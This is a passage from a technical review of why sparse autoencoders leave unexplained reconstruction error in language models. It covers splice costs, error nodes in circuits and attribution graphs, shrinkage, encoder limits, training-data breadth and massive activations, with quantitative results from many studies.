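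Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the language model to its SAE instead of the reverse. If later layers learn to work with reconstructions, the model loses less performance without any change to the dictionary. That could be useful to someone who wants a model that runs on interpretable latents, but it is weak evidence about the original model, whose later layers never learned to work with reconstructions.

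By Lakatos's standard, output-based training is a reasonable change to the protective belt. It assumes that the training objective is at fault, which leads to a testable prediction that a dictionary of the same width and L0 can preserve the model's behaviour much better. Smaller performance losses when reconstructions replace activations confirm that prediction, but they don't confirm the recovery premise that the latents are the model's own features.

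### Whether a lower splice cost means a better description

An SAE could preserve a model's output without describing how the model produces it. In an extreme case, each latent would represent a prediction, such as "the next token is *Paris*", and its direction would make the later layers output that token. If the encoder could compute the prediction from the activation, replacing the activation with its reconstruction might barely increase the model's loss. But the latents would not show how facts and grammar led the model to *Paris*. This is a reason to keep reconstruction error in the objective when training an SAE to preserve the model's output.

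The performance lost when reconstructions replace activations is also informative only for a sparse dictionary, since copying the activations would lose no performance. Even then, it shows whether the reconstruction contains what later layers need, but not whether those layers compute with the individual latents.

SAEs with nearly equal splice scores can differ greatly in how well their individual latents track known concepts. *Size Doesn't Matter* compares a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B with two versions whose encoder compares the activation's direction with each latent's, so that the activation's length matters less. All three explained nearly the same share of variance, and their splice scores differed by at most 0.002. But on a test of how well the best single latent could predict a label across eight datasets, the standard SAE scored 0.67 and the other two 0.81.

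In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE trained on the full data recovered slightly more loss than the one trained on a hundredth of it, but scored lower on a similar single-latent test (0.67 against 0.70). The difference could be due to chance, and which SAE does better varies across the study's other tests. According to the study, SAEs that behave alike when spliced in may not have learned the same features.

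### Splicing at several layers at once

Explaining a computation with several steps usually requires SAEs at several layers, and splicing them all in at once degrades the model much more than splicing in one. Each later SAE receives activations that earlier splices have altered, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung et al., 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs of 65,536 latents, 160 of them active. Splicing ordinary SAEs into four to seven layers raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats. Even at 1.59 nats, the correct token typically loses about 80% of its probability, so an explanation of how these latents interact across layers would describe a badly damaged model.

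Poduval and colleagues suspected that ordinary SAEs waste latents on information that the residual stream merely carries forward. They therefore fitted a linear map, plus an offset, from the activation at each selected layer to the activation at the next one, and trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. If $A$ is the map, $c$ the offset and $\hat{r}$ the new SAE's output, rescaled to the activation's units, the reconstruction at the later layer is

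$$\hat{x}_{\text{later}} = A\,\hat{x}_{\text{earlier}} + c + \hat{r} .$$

In Gemma, this roughly halved the loss added by splicing, to between 0.74 and 1.09 nats. The results for Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, are more mixed. The new SAEs explained less of the variance at every L0 tested (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs), but they preserved the model's behaviour better at every L0 when each SAE received the original activation. With 320 active latents, they raised the loss only from 2.26 to 2.40. When each SAE instead received the output of the earlier splices, the new SAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents, but ordinary SAEs did better when very few were active.

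Poduval and colleagues conclude that their method steers dictionaries towards the directions that later computation uses. Part of the gain could instead come from using more latents. In the formula above, each reconstruction includes the previous one, so the reconstruction at the fourth selected layer uses the latents of all four SAEs. With 160 active per layer, that is up to 640 latents, compared with 160 for an ordinary SAE. A comparison with equal totals might favour the method less. But additional latents should also have raised the variance explained, and it fell, so the larger total can't explain why reconstruction got worse while behaviour got better.

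Performance losses at different layers are also not additive. In Pythia, splicing ordinary SAEs into all four layers caused a much smaller loss than the sum of the four separate losses, especially when few latents were active. One possible reason is that SAEs at different layers drop some of the same information, which the model can lose only once. Researchers therefore have to measure the combined loss directly.

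### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Zeng and colleagues report a stranger result, in which splicing made a model's predictions better on average. Their SAE, called ScopeSAE, doesn't work at a fixed layer. For each token it uses the layer that seems to matter most for the prediction. To find that layer, they compute

$$s_l = \nabla_{x_l} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot x_l ,$$

a rough estimate of how much the log probability of the next token would fall if the activation $x_l$ at layer $l$ became zero. They standardise these scores across layers and pick the highest. One SAE learns to reconstruct the chosen activations from all the candidate layers, and during splicing each reconstruction goes back to the layer it came from.

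With 64 active latents in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, replacing activations with their reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats. A TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10 nats. Replacing activations also lowered the loss in three other models, by 0.12 to 1.15 nats.

The method uses the true next token to choose the layer, which could give it an unfair advantage. Zeng and colleagues checked this by using the model's own top prediction to choose the layer instead, and the loss fell by about as much, 0.21 nats. Choosing the layer isn't enough by itself to lower the loss, since splicing raised it by 0.08 nats when they trained a separate SAE for each layer and picked among them with the same rule.

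They attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. The error was almost perpendicular to the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the right token's probability fastest. But a gradient describes only very small changes. When they added the perpendicular part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.33 nats, so the model does respond to that part.

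ScopeSAE reproduces the original model poorly. Its squared error, as a fraction of the activation's squared length, was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the TopK SAE, and its KL divergence from the original predictions was about four and a half times the TopK SAE's. The improvement in loss came entirely from tokens that the model already predicted correctly, where loss fell by 0.44 nats. On the other tokens it rose by 0.14 nats. Splicing seems to have raised the probability that the model gives to tokens it already ranked first.

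More confidence lowers the average loss only if the model was underconfident before. Suppose a model always predicts one of two tokens and gives its top prediction a probability of 60%. Raising that probability to 80% lowers the loss from 0.59 to 0.50 if the prediction is right 80% of the time, but raises it from 0.67 to 0.78 if the prediction is right only 60% of the time. This kind of correction was possible for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model had been further trained to follow instructions, and its loss on the web pages used in the test was about 3.98 nats before splicing.

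The result therefore shows how to improve this model's predictions on this text, but a drop in loss after splicing doesn't show that the SAE has captured everything the model uses. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned this same SAE's decoder, as described earlier, to match the original model's predictions. The SAE's KL divergence was then slightly lower than the TopK SAE's, and splicing raised the loss by 0.07 nats.

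## Error terms in explanations of particular model behaviours

Splicing measures how much worse a model performs when researchers discard the error. Researchers who want to explain a single behaviour, such as how a model chooses between "is" and "are", usually keep the error. They draw a *circuit*, a diagram of the parts of the model that produce the behaviour and how those parts affect one another, and include the error as a separate part. The parts then add up exactly to what the model computed, but the error has no label.

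### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, drew circuits of this kind for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer, and rewrote each activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is an offset and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The equation is true by definition, because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms leave out. It would hold just as well for a dictionary with no latents at all. In these SAEs the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

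Every latent at every token position is a node in the diagram, and so is every error. A latent node contributes one number, while an *error node* in Pythia-70M contributes a vector of 512 numbers.

To find the nodes that matter, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They estimated how much the model's relative probabilities of "is" and "are" on the first prompt would change if they replaced one node's value with its value from the second. They kept the nodes with the largest effects, using the same criterion for error nodes as for latents, and these included some error nodes.

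### Faithfulness with and without the errors

A circuit is a good explanation only if it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. To test this, researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average value over many prompts and measure what remains. If $m$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb, the *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

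where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node averaged out. If the full model prefers the right verb by 6 units, the averaged-out model by 1 and the circuit by 4, the faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6.

Marks and colleagues found circuits of fewer than 100 nodes with a faithfulness above one half in Pythia-70M, but they allowed errors as nodes. When they replaced all the errors in the residual stream with their averages, even large circuits performed badly. Doing the same to the MLP and attention errors did less harm. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the same model with a different way of choosing nodes.

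The pattern fits the effect of splicing in SAEs one at a time, which raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58 nats in the residual stream, by 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and by at most 0.05 for attention outputs. Removing every residual error is close to splicing in SAEs at every layer at once, so a severe effect is unsurprising.

The errors can't produce the behaviour by themselves either. Averaging out a few of the most important latents destroyed the model's performance even when all the errors stayed in place. The model therefore needs both the latents and the errors for this task.

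### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Each of Anthropic's *attribution graphs* explains one output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from that of the MLP layers. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match is exact only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

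Suppose a model computes $y = x^2$ and a dictionary describes this as $y = 1.5x$. At $x = 2$ the dictionary gives 3 and the model gives 4, so an error term of 1 makes them match. If a researcher changes $x$ to 3 but keeps the error term at 1, the dictionary plus the error term gives 5.5, while the model gives 9. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of such changes in the original model and in a replacement with error terms added. One layer later the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Frozen error terms are probably only part of the reason, since the replacement also freezes attention patterns and the model's rescaling of activations.

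In these graphs, error nodes affect other nodes but nothing affects them, so a researcher who traces an output back to an error node has to stop there. Two scores measure how often this happens. *Completeness* is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from latents or the prompt and not from errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give:

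| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries are almost equally complete at each step, so the difference in the replacement score comes mostly from the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths (2.3 steps on average, against 3.7). If the cross-layer transcoder loses about 20% of the input to errors at each step, the share left after 2.3 steps is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. For the per-layer transcoders, which lose about 22% at each step, the share left after 3.7 steps is $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, so a modest error at each step can leave most of a long chain of reasoning unexplained.

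The share of error nodes also varies by prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers often most want to understand unusual prompts like this one. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say in a joint report from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that error nodes prevent them from tracing the important circuits in many cases.

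The joint report also tested two remedies on GPT-2, but neither improved the replacement score. Fine-tuning the transcoders on the model's output brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, and adding a linear shortcut to each transcoder lowered the reconstruction error. A dictionary can therefore improve on the usual measures without explaining more of the computation.

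### What the errors do in one grammatical task

In 2025, a team at AI Safety Camp investigated what error nodes contribute to a circuit, using Gemma 2 2B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. The model had to choose the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls" and not with the nearer noun, "assistants".

The team first found that faithfulness scores were erratic on prompts where the model hardly preferred either verb, because the denominator of the formula was close to zero. For example, if the full model scores 0.5, the averaged-out model 0.4 and the circuit 1.0, the faithfulness is 6. The team then kept only the prompts on which the model strongly preferred the right verb, about 16,400 of 50,500, and the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Even this average was misleading, because the circuit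 worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

They then ran the main experiment on the filtered prompts:

1. They averaged out the residual-stream errors at the last token before the verb, in every layer except the final two. The latents stayed in place, but faithfulness fell to 0.13.
2. With the errors still averaged out, they set selected latents back to the values they have in an undisturbed run. They had expected that one latent at layer 18, which responds to plural subjects, might be enough. It was not.
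3. Restoring about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.85. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 alone did little.

To locate the important errors, the team also averaged them out in blocks of neighbouring layers. Doing this to small blocks in the early and middle layers did only mild damage. Among blocks of eight layers, averaging out the errors in layers 11 to 18 did the most damage, lowering faithfulness to about 0.3. So the harmful errors mostly occur just before the latents whose restoration repairs the model.

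Not all error nodes help the model predict the correct verb. The one at layer 24 made the wrong verb more likely, which is one reason the team treated the last two layers separately.

### Half-finished features and rival explanations

The team hypothesized that the errors hold features the model has not finished building. In *cross-layer superposition*, a model can build a feature over several layers, each adding one part to the residual stream. For example, layers 16, 17 and 18 might add (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with later layers responding only to the sum, (1, 1, 1). An SAE at layer 18 could then learn a latent for the finished feature, while the SAEs at layers 16 and 17 might leave the parts in their errors.

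The hypothesis must also assume that the parts are too small to be worth a latent, because a part that appears regularly is also a direction, which an SAE could learn. But small features can end up in the error even if the model isn't constructing anything. Suppose three layers each add 0.3 to the strength of one ordinary feature, and each layer's SAE doesn't represent features with strength below 0.7. The strength is 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9, so the feature is in the error for the first two layers and appears as a latent at the third.

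These two cases are hard to tell apart. Researchers have looked for features spread over layers with *crosscoders*, dictionaries whose latents read from and write to several layers at once. Many crosscoder latents write to most layers, but Shi and colleagues note that this fits both features that several layers build jointly and features that one layer forms and later layers amplify. *fmxcoders* (2026) adds that the latents of standard crosscoders depend on only one or two layers on average, which makes them a poor test. The AI Safety Camp team tried to train crosscoders, but too many of the latents never activated.

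A simpler explanation is that the errors contain complete features that the SAEs failed to learn. The team found this hard to believe, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss features that matter for common grammar. But this is less unlikely than it seems, because the SAEs had the same design and similar training, and neighbouring layers share much of their content. A feature too weak for one SAE to learn may well be too weak for the next.

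The third possibility is that the errors contain nothing of interest, and that removing them gives later layers an input unlike any in training. One result counts against this as a full explanation. Replacing the errors with those from a prompt with the other kind of subject moved the model towards the other verb, so the errors carry some information about whether the subject is singular or plural. But this information need not come from an unlearned feature. If an SAE reconstructs a known "plural" latent too weakly, the missing strength goes into the error and carries the same information.

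The team set the errors to zero instead of to their average, which should disturb the model more. It did when they zeroed the errors in blocks of layers. In the restoration experiment, however, the model recovered better with the errors at zero than at their average, and its faithfulness reached 1 with 100 restored latents. No proposed explanation predicts both results.

The restoration result fits all three explanations. The restored latents encode whether the subject is plural, so restoring them would help regardless of what had gone wrong earlier. The experiment does show that most of the damage reaches the output through these latents. The team recognised that the experiment could refute its hypothesis but not confirm it.

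When an experiment removes part of a model, other parts can compensate, so a small drop in faithfulness doesn't prove that an error was unimportant. A fair comparison for the large drops would require errors known to consist of ordinary features, which the team did not have. Removing the linear and nonlinear errors separately would be more informative, but the team did not try this.

### What a circuit with an unlabelled term explains

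An error node makes an explanation of a model's behaviour exact without predicting anything, because researchers have to measure it again for every prompt. By contrast, an astronomer before 1915 could have made Newton's prediction for Mercury exact by adding an unexplained 43 arcseconds per century, and the same correction would have predicted Mercury's position in the following century.

A circuit with influential error nodes can still support claims about its latents. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could not tell profession from gender. They found 67 latents behind its decisions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and switched those off. On a balanced test set, accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, while accuracy on gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. This worked even though the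 errors had no labels. However, such a circuit can't support the claim that a model's decision depends only on the named latents, because the errors also influence it.

Researchers can treat the error in an error node as a quantity to reduce or study, or they can use the node to set the problem aside. Marks and colleagues plotted faithfulness with and without the error nodes, and suggested that the share of an effect attributed to these nodes could measure the quality of an SAE. Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs lower when more of the influence comes from errors, and they published the refusal they could not trace. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses influence from error nodes as one of the inputs to a classifier that detects faulty reasoning. Reporting only the faithfulness of a circuit that includes its error nodes overstates how much of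 the behaviour the dictionary explains.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE circuits with circuits made of neurons inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same grammatical tasks as Marks and colleagues. Neurons need no error term because they are the model's own coordinates. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, matching SAE circuits of similar size, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons for half the performance. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the earlier study's use of coordinates of each layer's output instead of the neurons inside it.

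Even without an error term, part of the circuit remained unexplained. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The rest remained in the circuit without a clear role, though researchers can at least examine them individually.

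## Explanations that blame the dictionary, its training or the measurement

An error node measures how much a dictionary misses, but not why. Defenders of sparse dictionary learning keep its premises and attribute the error to the SAE or to how researchers score it. The penalty used in training may shrink the latents, the encoder may pick the wrong ones, the training text may cover too much, or one huge direction may distort the score. Each fault has a repair, so researchers can check how much error the repair removes. All four faults are real, but every repair leaves some error.

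### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty charges an SAE for the strength of every active latent, so the SAE saves a little by making each one too weak. Suppose one latent is active, its direction has length 1, and the feature's true strength is $a$. The training objective is then smallest at the strength $z$ that minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z , \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 4 comes out at 3.5, and a feature weaker than 0.5 disappears.

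Shrinkage makes reconstructions too short, but short reconstructions are not proof of shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an SAE with any error at all will return reconstructions shorter than the activations, on average, even if it shrinks nothing. The paper therefore measures the *relative reconstruction bias* $\gamma$, the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the activations. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

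$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]} .$$

If an SAE always returns 3.5 for a feature of strength 4, $\gamma$ is 12.25/14, or 0.875. But if it reconstructs (4, 3, 1) as (4, 3, 0), the numerator and denominator are both 25, so $\gamma$ is 1. The reconstruction is too short because a feature is missing, and scaling it up would not reduce the error.

In SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on the neurons of a one-layer model, $\gamma$ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew. The paper corrects this with the *gated* SAE, whose encoder computes two numbers for each latent. The first determines whether the latent is active and the second sets its strength. The penalty applies only to the first, so it does little to shrink the strength, and $\gamma$ was about 1. JumpReLU SAEs reach a similar result by penalising the number of active latents,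 regardless of their strength. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty.

Gao and colleagues tested how much of the reconstruction error is due to shrinkage. They froze an SAE's dictionary and the set of latents active on each token, then adjusted only the latents' activation strengths to reduce the error. In ReLU SAEs the strengths tended to rise, as expected if the sparsity penalty had held them down. In TopK SAEs they moved less and in no particular direction. But the adjustment closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so the ReLU SAEs must also have had worse dictionaries or activated worse sets of latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) later replicated the test and found a larger effect. The adjustment raised the strengths in an L1 SAE by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap.

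Shrinkage can therefore be a large part of the error in an L1 SAE, but it can't explain the floors of about 0.19 in the scaling laws, because those come from TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's JumpReLU reconstructions were about 10% too short, but missing features can account for that, as explained earlier. Shrinkage also doesn't account for the linear error.

### Encoders that pick the wrong latents

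An SAE's encoder scores all the latents in one step, without checking whether one latent already accounts for what another responds to. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder scores each by its overlap with the activation. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the scores are 1 and 0.6. If both pass the threshold, the reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48), and the squared error is 36% of the activation's squared length. A higher threshold would fix this case, but the encoder would then miss the second feature whenever it is weak. The encoder could learn weights that cancel the overlap between two latents, but with more latents than dimensions it can't cancel every overlap at once.

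The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that, under fairly general conditions, this gap can't be zero. The proof concerns $N$ features in a space of $M$ dimensions, where $M$ is smaller than $N$ and up to $K$ features are active at once, with $K$ at least 2. If $M$ is at least about $K \log (N/K)$ and the feature directions are well spread out, a slower method can recover the features exactly. An SAE's encoder can't do this for every combination of active features. It computes $N$ scores from only $M$ coordinates, so before the threshold the scores can vary in only $M$ independent ways, and the threshold doesn't compensate for the missing dimensions.

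The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and it concerns the latents' strengths, not the reconstruction error. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) adds that the gap is largest when features are correlated or form hierarchies, as they probably often do in language models.

If weak encoders cause much of the error, a better method of choosing latents should reduce it without changing the dictionary. One such method, *matching pursuit*, picks the latent that overlaps most with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. In the example, it picks the first latent at strength 1, which leaves no remainder, so it never activates the second.

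Matching pursuit makes mistakes when both features are present. At strengths 2 and 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). The method picks the first latent and gives it a strength of 2.6 instead of 2, because the second feature points partly in the same direction. That leaves (0, 0.8), so the second latent gets only 0.64. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* corrects this by recalculating the strengths of all the chosen latents after each choice, which gives exactly 2 and 1. The recalculation is slow on the chips that run language models. *Gradient pursuit* replaces it with a single adjustment in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

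In 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with gradient pursuit, keeping the same dictionaries. On a one-layer model, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the original encoders with the same number of active latents. It did very badly with a random dictionary, so the gain depended on what the SAEs had learned. For one latent the team examined closely, the two methods gave similar activations when the feature was strongly present, but their weak activations were barely correlated. The team couldn't tell whether the weak activations were real features or noise.

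Engels and colleagues ran the same test on much larger dictionaries, the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They kept each dictionary fixed and used gradient pursuit to choose the same number of latents for each token as the encoder had chosen. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. Even if the 3–5% refers to percentage points of variance rather than a share of the error, the widest SAE would still leave about 17% of the variance unexplained.

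This result is surprising if nonlinear error comes from the SAE's own mistakes, as Engels and colleagues propose. Choosing the wrong latents is the most obvious mistake an SAE can make, so a method that chooses them more carefully should have reduced the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit mostly fixed easy linear errors such as shrinkage, though the Gemma Scope SAEs seem to have little shrinkage. Gradient pursuit is also not optimal, since it has no step for removing a latent it has already picked, and an exact method might do better.

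*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found a small gap, in a design whose latents each connect to only a few coordinates. Orthogonal matching pursuit chose about 82% of the same latents as the encoder and lowered the relative error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to better latent strengths. On an ordinary SAE, orthogonal matching pursuit ran about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

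These tests don't rule out that a weak encoder could cause error by affecting what the dictionary learns. A dictionary trained alongside a weak encoder has to learn directions that the encoder can detect, and these may not be the best directions for reconstruction. Gradient pursuit can't fix that after training, so a better encoding method would be needed during training as well.

O'Neill and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. *Sparse coding*, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, matched the true strengths more than 10% better than an SAE did, and its dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one. On GPT-2 small, they compared a standard encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer. With about 40 latents active, the deeper encoder lowered FVU from 6.2% to 5.1%, and its latents were about as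 interpretable as the standard encoder's in an automated test. This partly addresses the concern that a stronger encoder would find features the model can't use, although an interpretable latent may still play no part in the model's computation. Both SAEs had an L1 penalty, so newer designs may gain less.

In the most recent attempt, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, a method with no encoder that finds the latents' strengths and updates the dictionary as two parts of one optimisation. On artificial data, its advantage over methods with encoders grew as more features shared the same space. On language models, its single latents detected concepts better than those of existing SAEs trained on far more data, and they kept improving as width increased, while the other methods mostly levelled off. This is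 good evidence that better inference leads to better latents. It does not show that the minimum reconstruction error is lower, because SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error can differ widely on such tests.

### Training text that is too broad

Training an SAE with a fixed number of latents favors the features that most reduce its average error, so the features it learns depend on its training text. Suppose a feature for a particular disease occurs on one in 100,000 tokens of general text but one in 500 tokens of medical text. Leaving it out adds 200 times as much to the average error on medical text, so an SAE trained on medical text is far more likely to have a latent for it.

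*Resurrecting the Salmon* cites two cases where SAEs trained on broad data seem to have missed features that the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but its SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. In another study, SAEs trained on general text had no features for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data did.

If breadth is the problem, an SAE trained only on a narrow kind of text should leave less error on that text than an SAE of the same design and width trained on broad text. The error it removes should also be mostly linear, since missing features tend to produce linear error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby tested this in the same study by training JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, with the same widths as Gemma Scope's. They used about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens.

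The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's at every L0, and splicing them into the model preserved more of its performance. Their latents were also more specific. They included latents for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope latents active on the same text included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an".

As predicted, the remaining error was smaller, and a smaller share of it was linear. The study also reports a higher nonlinear fraction of variance unexplained than Gemma Scope's, and it defines that fraction as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. If the comparison uses that definition, the nonlinear error grew and all of the improvement came from the linear part. That would fit the results at layer 20 on general text, where widening the dictionary also reduced only the linear error.

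The wide medical SAEs may also have had too little data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs with up to a million latents on 49 million tokens, while the SAEs with 128,000 latents in the Llama experiments could benefit from about 160 million different activations. Medical questions are more repetitive than general text, so SAEs trained on them may need fewer activations. But with more data, the medical SAEs might have left even less error.

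Narrowing the training set makes the task easier but doesn't make the dictionary more complete. An SAE trained on medical text describes what the model does with medical text, so describing the whole model would take many such SAEs and some way to combine them. This limitation isn't a problem for a hospital checking one application. It matters more for safety, because harmful behavior may occur on kinds of text that nobody thought to include in the SAE's training data.

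### A dominant direction that hides the error

The fourth explanation, unlike the first three, is not about why SAEs leave so much error but about a score that can make the error look far too small. Enormous values on a few tokens, called *massive activations*, can put nearly all of the variance in a model's activations along one direction. Early MLP layers produce these values, and other tokens attend strongly to the tokens that have them.

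Delisle and Tan show how this distorts FVU. Let $w_1$ be the share of the variance that lies along the main direction. The error splits into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it, and the two squared lengths add up. Total FVU is therefore a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, which leaves

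$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1} .$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the main direction holds 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% in the other directions. Total FVU is 0.037%, and dividing that by 0.112% gives the 33% mentioned earlier. Delisle and Tan checked this approximation in nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%.

The score outside the main direction is usually more informative, because the main direction often has little to do with the text's meaning. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along that direction with the average value for its position in the text. The loss barely changed in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models. An SAE for these models can therefore get most of its score by reproducing something that depends mainly on position. In Qwen, however, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44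 nats.

The main direction also uses up latents. On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen spent about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that partly overlap with it. One latent pointing along it would have been enough, but several overlapping ones can do the same job if their other components cancel out. TopK training doesn't favor one latent over many, whereas an L1 penalty does, because using several requires larger strengths. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the most important latents became far more consistent from one training run to the next. So the designs that fixed shrinkage reintroduced this problem, although the added penalty reduced the error outside the main direction by less than 1%.

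Their own repair is to remove the main direction from every activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back after reconstruction. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Variance in main direction | Total unexplained | Unexplained outside it | The same, after the repair | Reduction in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 43.8% |
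| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 2.8% |

The repair cut the error outside the main direction by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models, probably because Qwen's SAEs wasted latents on ordinary tokens too. They used about 27 of their 64 latents on directions that overlap with the main one, compared with one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. However, the repaired SAEs carry one extra number per token, the activation's value along the main direction. When Delisle and Tan allowed one fewer latent to compensate, Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement and three other models kept 68–80%.

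The same finding therefore makes the anomaly look larger but also explains part of it. In Qwen, the corrected score puts the error at 33% rather than 0.04%, which is large enough to need explaining, but about a third of that error came from a fault in training. In the other models, fixing the fault removes much less error than the corrected score reveals.

The correction matters less for the SAEs behind the main results on dark matter. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error score outside the main direction is typically only 2–5% higher than the total score. It is about twice the total score for the newer Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times for Qwen-Scope. But Qwen-Scope's training left out tokens with extreme activations, and when Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of tokens to imitate this, the two scores nearly agreed. Skipping the first token of each text works for Llama 3.1 8B but isn't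 enough for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the main direction still holds 99.7% of the variance.

After the repair, the SAEs still left between 11% and 28% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Some of this error is due to their small size and limited training data, since they had only four latents per coordinate and trained on 5 million activations. In one set of runs on GPT-2, removing the main direction cut the error outside it by 3%, doubling the width cut it by 12%, and doubling the number of active latents cut it by 24%. A method without a learned dictionary leaves more error. In Gemma 2 9B, choosing the best 64 principal components (the perpendicular directions with the most variance) separately for each token left 44% unexplained, about twice as much as the SAE. Most of the variance outside the main direction seems to have the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to capture.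 The rest could be features that a larger SAE would learn, or curved or dense structure that no sparse sum of directions describes well.

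## Explanations that blame the assumption of sparse linear features

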